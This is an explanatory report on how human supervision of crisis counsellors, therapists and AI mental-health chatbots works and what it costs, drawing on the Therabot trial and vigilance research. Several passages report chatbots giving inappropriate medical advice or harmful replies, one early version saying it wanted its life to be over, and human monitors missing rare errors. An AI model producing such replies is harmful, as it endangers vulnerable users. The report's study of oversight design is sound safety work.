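In later monitoring for RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, researchers visited ten centres and rated 241 calls, about 24 at each. How well counsellors followed the guidelines on asking about suicide still varied considerably between centres.

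*RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, describes how those monitors worked. They did not listen to callers who were under 18, refused monitoring, or could not consent, for example because they were psychotic or very intoxicated. The last exclusion is ethically understandable, but it probably removed some of the calls in which a mistake would have been most dangerous. If a caller was still at imminent risk when the call ended, the monitor could break silence and alert the centre. The rating form has a box for recording whether this prompted a rescue.

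Two monitors rated the same 18 calls to test the form. They agreed in 80% to 94% of calls on suicidal thoughts and past attempts, but in only 50% on the quality of rapport. On whether the counsellor had discussed the caller's feelings, their intraclass correlation was 0.00. Services can therefore rely on a live monitor to notice a skipped safety question, but need more than one opinion on whether a counsellor was warm.

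### Live supervision on today's crisis lines

In 2022 the Lifeline became 988, a three-digit number that Americans can call or text. The federal mental health agency SAMHSA sets out its quality rules in *Saving Lives in America* (2024). Centres must monitor between 0.5% and 3% of their contacts each month, live or from recordings. The Lifeline assigns each centre a random sample. At least 90% of a centre's counsellors should score 70% or higher. A counsellor who falls short for two quarters in a row may have to stop taking contacts until their work improves.

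988 handles about 600,000 contacts a month, according to the Partnership to End Addiction (2025), so these rules would mean monitoring between 3,000 and 18,000 of them. Even at the upper end, 97% of contacts would go unmonitored. *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (988 Lifeline, 2025) also requires centres to review transcripts and recordings after a complaint or a "sentinel event", such as the death of someone who had been in contact. A random sample gives a fair picture of a centre's work, and a review after a death may prevent another, but neither ensures that a supervisor is present when a conversation needs one.

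988 has a different rule for that, which requires supervisors at chat and text centres to be able to watch conversations live and communicate with the counsellor. Crisis Text Line, a service staffed largely by remote volunteers, works in a similar way. According to Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021), each supervisor watches three to 20 live conversations on a screen and can step into any of them. Supervisors also sort incoming texts by urgency. Unlike volunteers, they can see a texter's phone number, and they can arrange outside help for someone in danger. In a job advertisement, Crisis Text Line says supervisors lead in high-risk situations, including "active rescues".

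Supervisors can each watch 20 written conversations at once, but not 20 phone calls, because they can read one exchange while the people in another are still typing. They will still miss things, and they partly depend on counsellors to ask for help.

Counsellors do not always ask for help. *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, an Australian study, covers about 110 crisis line workers who had a support worker available throughout their shift. Only 30% had spoken to that person during a call on the shift they described, and 15.5% had not spoken to them before, during or after it. Some probably had no need, but others may not have realised that a call was going wrong, just as trainees miss things in their own sessions. CrisisCrowd, which surveyed crisis counsellors in 2023, recommends making sure they all feel able to ask a shift supervisor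 urgent questions.

### The cost of one supervisor per session

If a supervisor watches every session, each hour of therapy takes two hours of clinical time. For a counselling student who sees clients for five hours a week, a weekly hour of individual supervision based on her own account takes one hour of the supervisor's time. Watching all her sessions and then discussing them for an hour takes six. A supervisor with 30 hours a week for this work could take on 30 students by relying on their accounts, but only five by watching every session.

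Supervisors would spend most of that time on sessions in which nothing dangerous happens. Even on the Australian crisis line, suicide was imminent in only 1% of calls, so supervising every call live would mean listening to about 99 other calls for each of those. Crisis Text Line's arrangement takes far less supervisor time because each supervisor covers three to 20 conversations at once. An hour of conversation therefore uses between three and 20 minutes of a supervisor's time.

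Crisis services have few people to spare even for that. Leaders at nearly three-quarters of 988 centres say they are understaffed, according to Psychiatric News' *988 call centers report staffing recruitment challenges*. GAO, the US government's audit office, notes that SAMHSA measures 988's capacity mainly by how many contacts come in, what share of them counsellors answer and how quickly. A centre that moves someone from answering calls to watching them will tend to answer a smaller share of contacts and take longer to answer them.

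The numbers are much larger for AI counselling. If each of the roughly 26 million American adults who use chatbots for emotional support had one half-hour conversation a week, watching the conversations one at a time would take 325,000 supervisors working 40 hours a week. If each supervisor watched 20 conversations at once, it would still take 16,250 supervisors, and more in practice, because people do not spread their conversations evenly over the day and night.

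### Interrupting before harm is done

Trainees seem to learn about as much from delayed supervision, so it is hard to justify this expense for teaching alone. The better reason to watch live is that the supervisor can still change what happens. People can get worse during a single conversation. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites a study in which suicidal urgency fell in 16% of helpline users, stayed the same in 76% and seemed to get worse in 8%. A live supervisor who notices someone getting worse can suggest a question, take over or send help, while a reviewer who reads the transcript the next day can only follow up. No trial has measured how often such interventions prevent harm.

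The benefit also depends on the supervisor having time to act. A volunteer on a text line takes a minute or so to write a reply, so the supervisor has time to read the conversation and send advice. An AI system answers in seconds, so the user will probably have read a dangerous message by the time the supervisor has, unless the system holds each message until a person approves it. The supervisor could still stop the next message or take over the conversation, which may be enough when the danger builds gradually.

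A company that wanted this protection would have to direct supervisors to the riskiest conversations, as Crisis Text Line does with incoming texts, and keep enough supervisors on duty at night. It would also need a way to reach a user in danger. Crisis Text Line's supervisors have a phone number to give the emergency services, but a chatbot company may have only an email address.

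## Does supervision help clients?

Live and delayed supervision seem to work about equally well, but that doesn't show that either one helps clients. To find out, researchers have to test whether clients do better when their therapists are supervised than when they aren't. Ellis and Ladany wrote in 1997 that many people consider this the "acid test" of supervision, but few researchers have carried it out well. O'Leary (2021), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Clinical Supervision and Client Outcomes*, found only 12 published studies that measured how clients were doing after therapy, and only two of those compared supervision with none. AAMFT's *Outcomes Framework for Supervision*, an article for American family therapists, concedes that the evidence is still insufficient. It adds that supervisors use techniques they learned from their own supervisors, who learned them the same way.

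### The pooled results

In *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues reviewed 32 studies with 1,614 therapists and 2,282 patients, and could pool the results of 13. They reported each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores vary between people), with a correction for small samples. On symptom measures, a negative g favours supervision. If a depression questionnaire has a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, a g of −0.24 means that the patients of supervised therapists scored an average of 2.4 points lower than the comparison group.

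| Outcome | Comparisons | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval | g against no supervision | g against another form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists' competence | 7 | 0.47 | −0.14 to 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Therapeutic alliance | 8 | 0.52 | −0.24 to 1.27 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| Patients' symptoms | 9 | −0.24 | −0.48 to 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.11 |

The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. All three intervals include zero, so none of the pooled effects is statistically significant. The result for symptoms comes closest to significance. It is compatible with no benefit, but also with an improvement of about half a standard deviation, which most services would welcome.

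Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of all three results as very low, the bottom grade in the system medical reviewers commonly use. Only three of the 16 randomised trials had a low risk of bias. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and there were too few studies to check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Supervision in these studies was also short, averaging about nine sessions over 13 weeks. A trainee in NHS Talking Therapies would have about 13 hours of individual supervision in that time, one each week, and the supervision would then continue.

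### Supervision compared with what?

Much of the uncertainty comes from mixing trials that compare supervision with no supervision and trials that compare two forms of supervision, often only slightly different. The bug-in-the-eye trial by Weck and colleagues, for example, compared messages on a screen with video review. If both forms help equally, the difference between the groups is zero, however much each form helps. The pooled figure of 0.47 for competence therefore averages the effect of having supervision with the differences between forms of it.

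The last two columns of the table show that supervision has large, statistically significant effects on competence and alliance when compared with no supervision, but effects close to zero when compared with another form of supervision. The trial of motivational interviewing by Smith and colleagues made both comparisons. According to Schreyer and colleagues, counsellors with live supervision became significantly more competent than those with none, and counsellors supervised from tapes did so marginally, but the two supervised groups did not differ.

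This reading of the data is plausible but weakly supported. Each of the four figures for competence and alliance is based on three or four comparisons, and the difference between the two kinds of trial is not statistically significant. Therapists with no supervisor also go without encouragement and the sense that somebody will ask how things went, so these trials cannot show whether the supervisor's expertise made the difference. Very brief supervision seems to have less effect. When Schreyer and colleagues left out trials with fewer than three supervision sessions, the effect on competence rose to 0.74 and became significant.

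Supervision's effect on patients' symptoms is small and not statistically significant against either comparison. One reason may be that the competence scales measure something only loosely connected with recovery. Schreyer and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found no link between patients' outcomes and either competence or adherence, and a smaller one that found a modest link for competence but none for adherence. Supervision can also only improve on what the therapy achieves, and psychotherapy for depression has a fairly small effect.

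### Therapists with no supervisor

Training bodies require supervision, so researchers can seldom withhold it from trainees. The main trial comparing supervised and unsupervised therapists is a 2006 Australian study by Bambling and colleagues, which O'Leary describes. Its 127 therapists offered 127 adults with major depression eight sessions of problem-solving treatment, a brief therapy that teaches people to work through practical difficulties. Some therapists had no supervision, and the others had eight supervision sessions focused either on skills for building the alliance or on what was happening between therapist and client.

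Clients of the supervised therapists finished with significantly lower depression scores than clients of the unsupervised therapists, and the kind of supervision made no difference. Only 6.2% of the supervised therapists' clients left treatment early, compared with 30.6% of the others. The lower dropout rate may matter more for client safety, because a service can do little for a depressed person who has stopped coming.

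The trial has weaknesses that could have inflated these differences. O'Leary notes that it was too small, that the researchers did not report blinding anyone to group assignment, and that therapists' own belief in supervision may have affected the results. The supervised therapists also had one of their eight supervision sessions before they met the client. *Empirical research in clinical supervision*, by Kühne, Maas and colleagues, records differences between the groups after the first therapy session. Some of the benefit that readers credit to two months of supervision may therefore have come from a single good briefing before therapy began.

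The other study with an unsupervised group, by Bradshaw and colleagues (2007), followed British mental health nurses who had trained in psychosocial treatment for people with schizophrenia. Clients whose nurse also had workplace supervision improved more in overall symptoms and in symptoms such as hallucinations. Their social functioning improved no more than the comparison group's. But the comparison group came from an earlier period, and the researchers did not assign anyone at random, so other changes in the services could explain the result.

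A third trial shows more clearly what supervision adds to a therapist's training, though it did not measure clients' outcomes. In *Is Supervision Necessary?* (2016), Rakovshik, McManus and colleagues randomly assigned 61 mental health professionals in Russia and Ukraine to three groups. Two groups got 20 hours of online CBT training over three months. One of these also had three half-hour supervision sessions over Skype, in which therapists discussed a patient with the supervisor and practised techniques in role-plays. The third group was a waiting-list control. Each month, both training groups filled in a worksheet applying what they had learned to a case, so that the researchers could separate the effect of supervision from the effect of preparing for it.

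Each therapist submitted recordings of real sessions, which a rater scored on the 11-item Cognitive Therapy Scale. The average score per item, out of 6, changed as follows:

| Group | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Online training and supervision | 2.33 | 3.56 |
| Online training and worksheet only | 2.39 | 2.87 |
| Waiting for training | 2.09 | 2.17 |

The supervised group, which had 90 minutes of supervision on top of 20 hours of teaching, did significantly better than both of the others. Therapists who had the training without a supervisor did not do significantly better than those still waiting for it. But the supervised group's average of 3.56 per item comes to about 39 points over the 11 items, just short of the 40 that CBT trials conventionally require.

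Rakovshik and colleagues acknowledge a reason for caution: the same researcher supervised the therapists and rated their recordings, because few accredited CBT therapists speak Russian. She did not know whether a recording came from before or after the training, but she knew whom she had supervised. A second rater, who did not know which group the therapists were in, scored 14 of the recordings and agreed closely with her (ICC = 0.85). That makes serious bias less likely, although 14 recordings is a small sample.

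The trial of competence feedback by Weck and colleagues showed that better-trained therapists do not necessarily have healthier patients. Martino and colleagues found a similar result in a larger trial of supervision in motivational interviewing. According to Kühne and colleagues' summary, counsellors whose supervisors concentrated on the method became more competent than those with their usual supervision, but their patients were no more likely to stay in treatment or cut down on drugs. The trial had 450 patients, so this result is harder to dismiss as the product of a small sample. The new supervision also cost more.

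### Does it matter who the supervisor is?

In two studies, clients' outcomes varied little with who supervised their therapist, although one might expect the clients of good supervisors to do better than those of poor ones if supervision helps. Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) analysed five years of records from a Canadian mental health centre, where 23 supervisors had overseen 175 therapists in training and about 6,500 clients. They estimated that less than 1% of the variation in clients' outcomes was associated with the supervisor. Whipple, Hoyt and colleagues (2020), in *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, repeated the analysis at an American university counselling centre, with 39 supervisors, 80 therapists and 3,030 clients, and also found a figure below 1%.

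The two studies show that clients at these centres did about equally well whoever supervised their therapist. Neither analysis compared supervised therapists with unsupervised ones, so neither could have detected a benefit that all supervisors provide. Suppose that supervision took five points off every client's distress score, whoever the supervisor was. Each supervisor's clients would then do equally well on average, so supervisors would explain none of the variation, even though each client would be five points worse off without supervision.

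Supervisors at one centre might differ so little partly because they work under the same rules and with similar trainees. At the Canadian centre, every trainee had a weekly hour of individual supervision and two hours in a group, so trainees heard more than their own supervisor's ideas. Clients also came for fewer than five sessions on average, which gave supervisors little time to influence a case. Differences might be larger between clinics, or between a trained supervisor and an untrained one.

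A smaller study by Callahan and colleagues (2009) gave a very different estimate, that supervisors accounted for 16% of the variation in clients' outcomes. The study had only nine supervisors and 76 clients, and the result was not statistically significant. A few unusually difficult cases assigned to one supervisor could produce a figure like that. O'Leary describes another study in which clients did worse if the supervisor had an agreeable personality. The researchers tested so many correlations that this one may be a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that supervisors should be tougher.

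We may learn more from what supervisors do than from who they are. Schoenwald and colleagues (2009) studied 1,979 young people with serious antisocial behaviour whose families were receiving multisystemic therapy, an intensive treatment with a detailed protocol for supervisors as well as therapists. The young people's behaviour improved more where supervisors followed the structure and process of that protocol more closely. The study cannot establish that closer adherence caused the improvement, because well-run services may have both conscientious supervisors and better results. But it included 122 supervisors at various sites, so it covered a wider range of practice than a single-centre study could.

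Robbins and colleagues (2018) added observation of therapists' work to the supervision of family therapists treating young people with behaviour problems. The young people with the most serious problems improved more than those whose therapists had supervision as usual, but the milder cases did not, and family functioning was no better in either group. This is more encouraging for direct observation than the trial by Monson and colleagues, in which playing recordings brought no extra benefit. However, the supervisors who used observation were also more experienced, which may explain the difference.

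### Does discussing a patient help that patient?

Most trials randomly assign therapists to receive supervision or not. Andersson and colleagues randomly assigned patients instead. Every therapist in their trial had supervision for only some of their patients, and the researchers compared these patients with the rest. Schreyer and colleagues report that the patients who were not discussed in supervision did slightly better.

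Andersson and colleagues and Schreyer and colleagues both suggest, as an explanation, that therapists used what they learned about one patient in treating the others. A therapist who realises in supervision that she avoids asking one anxious patient to face his fears may stop avoiding it with everyone. The comparison patients would then get much of the benefit, and the trial would find no difference even if supervision was helping them all.

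Steinhelber and colleagues found something similar in 1984. They asked 51 trainees how much supervision they had received for each of 237 patients, and the amount did not predict how well the patient did. Trainees probably spend more supervision time on patients who are struggling, which could hide a real benefit. Some patients were also still in treatment when the researchers measured their progress.

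It matters a great deal for client safety whether supervision mainly improves therapists' general skill or their decisions about particular cases. Better general skill can help patients the supervisor has never heard of. But a supervisor can notice that a patient has been hoarding tablets only if the therapist brings up the case, and then only that patient is safer. A trial that measures average symptoms will mostly detect the first kind of benefit. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI counsellor might help one user or give the developers a reason to change how the system responds to everybody.

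### When supervision is bad

Supervision can do harm as well as fail to help. *Beyond the “Acid Test”* (Milne, 2014) cites a survey by Ellis of 363 therapists under supervision. It found that 36% were currently receiving harmful supervision, and a third of the therapists judged that inadequate supervision was harming their clients. Ellis concluded that "some supervisors are harming supervisees and harming clients".

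These are the therapists' own judgements, and a trainee who has just had a bad evaluation may judge her supervisor harshly. The third of therapists who thought their clients were suffering could not know how those clients would have done under a different supervisor. Even so, a rate this high is hard to attribute to resentment alone, and it fits with how often trainees keep quiet about their supervisors' failings.

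Supervision can be inadequate without anybody behaving badly. A supervisor may cancel sessions or pay little attention to the clients, and many supervisors, Milne says, have never learned how to supervise. Supervisor and therapist can also collude in avoiding difficult subjects, because both may prefer a friendly conversation to an awkward one about a session that went wrong. Nothing then changes, but the therapist has still had her weekly hour. A regulator who counted only hours of supervision could not tell her apart from a colleague whose supervisor had caught a serious mistake.

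Researchers have done little to look for negative or unexpected effects of supervision. Of the 19 publications that Kühne and colleagues reviewed, 12 described no such effects. Two mentioned some without saying what they were, two reported problems unrelated to the supervision, and three described therapists who felt stressed, anxious or overloaded while being supervised. Drug trials routinely record harms. If supervision trials did the same, the results might explain why average benefits are so small, since harm from bad supervision could partly offset the benefits of good supervision.

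Supervision may also have benefits that symptom scores don't measure. Schreyer and colleagues cite a survey in which therapists with regular supervision had fewer signs of exhaustion from work. A survey cannot show that supervision caused this difference, but a service that loses fewer therapists to burnout can treat more people.

### Alerts when clients get worse

Milne cites a review of clinical trials in which about 35% of clients did not benefit from therapy and 5% to 10% got worse. Because therapists tend to miss clients who are getting worse, some services use software that compares each client's questionnaire scores with expected progress and sends an alert if the client falls behind.

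Three trials brought clients' scores into supervision, with mixed results. The most favourable, by Reese and colleagues (2009), included 28 trainees and about 100 clients. One group of trainees discussed their clients' session-by-session ratings with the supervisor each week, while the other had ordinary supervision. The first group's clients improved more, though the difference was small to moderate. O’Leary adds that the first group's confidence in their own abilities was moderately related to how well their clients did, but hardly related in the other group. The scores may have helped trainees judge their own work more realistically, but it is unclear whether the correlation was statistically significant.

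Grossl and colleagues (2014) ran a similar trial with 138 clients and found no significant difference in outcomes. The therapists who discussed client feedback were more satisfied with their supervision, but satisfaction is a poor guide to whether supervision works.

Davidson and colleagues (2017) came closest to testing an alarm for supervisors. In one group, the therapist and supervisor received information about the client's progress, along with alerts when the client was getting worse. In the other, only the therapist received the progress information, and no one received alerts. According to Kühne and colleagues, clients in the group without alerts ended up significantly less distressed, and the difference remained at follow-up.

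The trial is weak evidence that alerts are harmful, because it had only 16 clients in one group and 25 in the other, many clients and therapists dropped out, and the group without alerts had more therapy sessions. But the result is a reason to doubt that warning a supervisor is enough to make clients safer. The supervisor still has to read the warning, work out what has gone wrong and persuade the therapist to do something different, and the new approach has to help.

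AAMFT recommends a form of monitoring in which therapist and supervisor agree on concrete targets for each client. Its example is a 16-year-old with anorexia from a violent home, whose therapist tracks her weight and the number of visits home without an incident. These measures are sensible and harder to misread than a general impression that therapy is going well. But the article treats her weight gain as a sign that the supervision is effective. One patient's weight gain can show that she is recovering, but not whether her supervisor, therapist or paediatrician contributed.

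To copy this method, a chatbot company would first have to ask its users to fill in questionnaires or have a screening model estimate distress from their conversations. But a user who is getting worse may stop writing, which would leave the model with no text to score.

### Rare serious harm

For the oversight of AI counselling, the biggest gap in this research is that it hardly ever measures whether supervision prevents rare, serious harm, such as a suicide after a therapist has missed the warning signs. The trials measure average skill and average symptoms, and rare harm barely changes these averages. Suppose supervision spared one client in every 1,000 a catastrophic 40-point rise on a distress scale with a standard deviation of 10, and did nothing for the other 999. The average score would differ by only 0.04 points (g = 0.004), and every trial described here would have reported that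 supervision had no effect.

Counting serious harms directly does not work either, unless the trial is enormous. If serious harm occurred in one treatment out of 1,000, there would be about two cases among the 2,282 patients in all the studies that Schreyer and colleagues gathered. A trial would need about 47,000 clients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that supervision halved this risk. That is roughly 41 times as many people in total as in all those studies. The Martino trial recorded 27 adverse events, none related to the supervision. This is reassuring about the method it tested, but it does not show how many harms supervision prevented.

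Milne argues that safety should come before effectiveness in judging supervision, on the medical principle of first doing no harm. He also objects to treating clients' outcomes as the only test, since so much has to happen between a supervisor's advice and a client's recovery. He proposes that researchers check each step, asking whether the supervisor had suitable training, whether the supervision was good, whether the therapist learned from it and whether she then did anything differently with clients, before asking whether the clients got better.

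This approach suits safety research because failures at the earlier steps are much more common than deaths. The monitors on American crisis lines, for example, found that counsellors had failed to ask half of callers about suicidal thoughts. Researchers could randomly assign services to different kinds of supervision and count how often therapists omit such questions. This trial would need far fewer clients than one that counted suicides, but researchers would still have to assume that asking the questions makes people safer.

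AI companies could run much larger trials than any clinic. With millions of users, a company could randomly assign 94,000 conversations to two forms of human oversight and compare how often the chatbot gave a dangerous answer. It could not ethically leave one group without safeguards already known to be necessary, but it could test whether a more expensive form of review adds any benefit. It would be harder to learn what happened to the users, because a chatbot company may only see that somebody has stopped logging in, while a clinic usually hears if a patient is admitted to hospital or dies.

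## What happens when people review every AI message?

Staff at Dartmouth College read every message in the first published trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, which is human-in-the-loop oversight in the strict sense. Nicholas Jacobson and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz began developing the chatbot, Therabot, in 2019. The trial gives some idea of what such review catches and how much work it takes.

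### The Therabot trial

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted its users daily to talk to it, and for another four they could continue without prompts.

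Users sent 260 messages each on average and spent a little over six hours with the app. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice.

These interventions were rare compared with the number of messages. At 260 messages each, 106 users would have sent about 27,600 messages. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. That figure leaves out any mistakes they missed.

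### Before or after sending?

Reports of the Therabot trial disagree about whether staff read the chatbot's replies before or after users received them. A New York Times article, reprinted as The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, describes a person reviewing each message before it was sent. But the trial's paper describes review after sending. National Elf Service's summary of the paper, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, explains that trained staff supervised the replies "post-transmission" and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate.

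Jacobson's account fits the paper. He said on the podcast *Depresh Mode Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (Maximum Fun, 2025) that the team monitored every message to and from Therabot in "near real-time", and that he read nearly all of them himself in the first half of the trial and did not sleep much. The 13 corrections would also be hard to explain if staff had reviewed replies before they were sent, because staff who blocked a bad reply would have had no reason to contact the user about it.

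Replies were sent before anyone reviewed them, so all 13 inappropriate ones must have reached users. A user who received unsuitable medical advice late at night could have acted on it before staff got in touch. Reviewing replies before sending them would have prevented this, but every user would have had to wait for a reviewer, including those who wrote in the middle of the night because they could not sleep.

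Post-send review also made the trial more informative about Therabot itself than pre-send review would have, because participants read what the model had written rather than text a clinician had already improved. According to Valley News (2026), a Vermont law signed in June 2026 takes the stricter approach, requiring a licensed professional to check AI-written mental health advice before it reaches patients.

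### Did users get better?

After four weeks, Therabot users' depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.13 points on average, compared with 2.63 for people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Dartmouth publicised a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but people on the waiting list improved about half as much as Therabot users, so some of that reduction would probably have happened anyway. Anxiety and concerns about weight also fell more among Therabot users, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.84 and 0.82 at four weeks.

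A waiting list is a weak comparison. The psychiatrist John Torous, who was not involved in the trial, points out in the Times article that ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, might have had a similar effect. Participants knew whether they had access to the chatbot, and some were also having other treatment.

The results come from a supervised system. At least 78 of the 106 users had no intervention, so the interventions probably explain little of the average improvement. They may have mattered a great deal to the few people who needed them. The trial cannot show what would have happened to the users involved in the 15 safety interventions if nobody had been reading the messages.

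In August 2026, Dartmouth's Therabot was available only in approved studies, and Heinz told Valley News that he could not say when, or whether, it would reach the market. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), published in July, describes several trials in clinical settings that were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the system into use with clinical standards for monitoring safety and outcomes.

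In 2025 the team hoped for regulatory clearance, but Heinz now doubts that the US Food and Drug Administration will ever approve Therabot. He says the agency is used to products that stay the same, such as drugs, while Therabot is meant to keep changing. A review of one version may therefore not be a reliable guide to the next.

### How much reading is that?

The reviewing work can be roughly estimated from the length of the messages. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), people talking to a chatbot about stress wrote an average of 284 words over 12.8 messages, or about 22 words per message. Suppose Therabot's users wrote messages of that length and its replies averaged 60 words. A user's 260 messages and their replies would then contain about 21,400 words. A reviewer who read 240 words a minute and took another five seconds to judge each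 reply would need about 1 hour 50 minutes per user.

For the 106 users in the trial, that comes to about 195 hours. If they had all started together and finished in four weeks, the reading would have taken about 49 hours a week, which is consistent with Jacobson's reported lack of sleep.

The table scales the estimate up to 100,000 users, assuming each reviewer can read for 30 hours a week. It also shows what happens if reviewers skim at twice the speed without stopping to judge each reply, or if one reviewer stays with each conversation throughout.

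| How reviewers work | Time per user | Hours for 100,000 users | Reviewers needed for four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 45 minutes | 74,000 | 620 |
| Read and judge each reply | 1 hour 50 minutes | 184,000 | 1,540 |
| Stay with each conversation | 6 hours 10 minutes | 618,000 | 5,150 |

The number of reviewers could be double what a service would need. The trial's summary gives the hours of use for the four-week treatment period, but at least one user was active on 60 days, so some of the usage figures must include the follow-up. If the 260 messages were spread over eight weeks rather than four, a service would need half as many reviewers at any one time. It could easily need more if its users wrote longer messages or its chatbot wrote more.

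Even on the middle estimate, reviewing every message takes nearly as much clinical time per user as two therapy sessions. The user gets about six hours of supervised conversation, so each hour of a clinician's time provides about three times as much conversation as it would in face-to-face therapy. This helps a service with a long waiting list, but the gain is much smaller than people usually have in mind when they say that AI could make therapy available to everyone.

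Reviewing every message before it is sent takes more staff time than the reading alone, because reviewers have to be on duty whenever somebody might write. Mo, a medical chatbot run by the French health company Alan, limits the wait by requiring a general practitioner to rate every reply within 15 minutes. The practitioner can also edit replies or take over the conversation. Mo is not meant to handle high-risk conversations, so a 15-minute delay is more acceptable than it would be for someone thinking about suicide.

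Reading once a day is easier to staff. In *Collective Voice* (2025), a study of a chatbot for people recovering from eating disorders, two researchers checked all the conversations daily for 20 days. They were ready to intervene if the chatbot produced life-threatening content or encouraged self-harm, which it never did. They did not address other errors, such as misinformation, until the final interviews, because they wanted to see how users would deal with them. So even when someone reads every message, users may go on believing something false for days.

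### Why reviewers miss things

The estimate assumes that reviewers notice when a reply needs correcting, but people are bad at spotting problems that rarely occur. At the trial's rate of corrections, a reviewer working at the speed in the middle row would find a reply that needed correcting about once every 15 hours, or twice in a working week.

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in research prompted by radar operators missing signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one small step a second. It made a double jump twelve times in each half-hour, and they had to press a key when they saw one. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Reading conversations is more interesting than watching a pointer, and a reviewer can reread a message, so attention may fade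 more slowly. But the double jumps were much more frequent than Therabot's known mistakes.

Rarity makes even experts miss a larger share of problems. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. People who seldom find a problem apparently come to expect none, and need stronger evidence before they report one.

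No one has measured whether this happens to the same degree with chatbot transcripts. If it did, and Therabot's reviewers missed 30% of inappropriate replies, the trial would have had about 19 instead of 13. At that rate, more than 5,000 inappropriate replies would go uncorrected among 100,000 users, even though somebody had read every message. A service could find its own miss rate by copying the mammogram study and adding invented conversations with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue.

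Reviewers may also notice a questionable reply and decide that the AI is probably right. This is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system that is usually correct. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half.

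The doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, and their training should have made them suspicious. The trial may understate the problem, because people have more reason to stop trusting a system that is wrong in half of all cases than a chatbot that goes wrong once in 2,000 replies. But these doctors were trying to solve a case with some help, whereas a reviewer's only job is to look for mistakes.

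Such findings have led some developers to reject full review. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026), which describes the health company Grow Therapy's own AI coach, argues that full review could even make a service less safe. The studies of attention support only the conclusion that a reviewer catches fewer mistakes than a company might assume. A tired reviewer who misses 30% of bad replies still catches 70%. Full review would make a service less safe only if it took clinicians away from more useful work, or if the company relied on it and neglected other safeguards.

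### When full review is worth the cost

Therabot's early history shows why people need to read a new system's messages closely. The team trained the first version on messages from online peer-support forums. When the researchers typed that they were depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it had no energy to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. A later version was trained on videos that teach psychotherapy, and its replies were mostly "mm-hm" followed by blame for the user's mother. Only about one in ten of its replies was both acceptable and suited to the user. After experts wrote the training conversations, about nine in ten were.

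Human reviewers are most useful at that stage, because mistakes are common enough to keep them alert and nobody yet knows which kinds to expect. As the system improves, reviewers find fewer problems per hour and become worse at spotting them, while the cost per user stays the same.

Jacobson defends full review as a starting point. When a listener asked how Therabot could solve the shortage of therapists if clinicians had to oversee it, he replied that "the starting point and the ending point don't need to be the same". He plans to reduce human review as evidence of safety builds up, and to use risk-detection models to pick out the messages that people should read.

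A team needs a period of full review before it can trust a screening model. If people read only the messages that the model flags, they never learn what it misses. In a trial where staff read everything, researchers can run the model on the same conversations and count how many of the staff's interventions it would have prompted. The Therabot trial had 28 interventions, enough for only a rough estimate. Even a model that would have prompted 27 of them might have missed a user in danger.

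A trial with a few hundred users is also small enough that full review is affordable, and research participants have a particular claim to protection from a treatment whose risks are unknown. A company that launches a chatbot to the public could review every message it sends to its first few hundred or thousand users, and do so again after a major change to the model.

### Approving the plan instead

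Doctors who supervise other clinicians approve the riskiest decisions, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, but seldom check every sentence said to a patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical consultations.

Their version of AMIE asks patients about their symptoms and history by text but is not allowed to offer a diagnosis or advise on treatment. A second AI agent checks each reply for personal medical advice before the patient sees it, and can revise the reply up to three times. After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps. A doctor reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The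 patient receives no diagnosis or treatment advice until the doctor approves it, which can be hours after the conversation.

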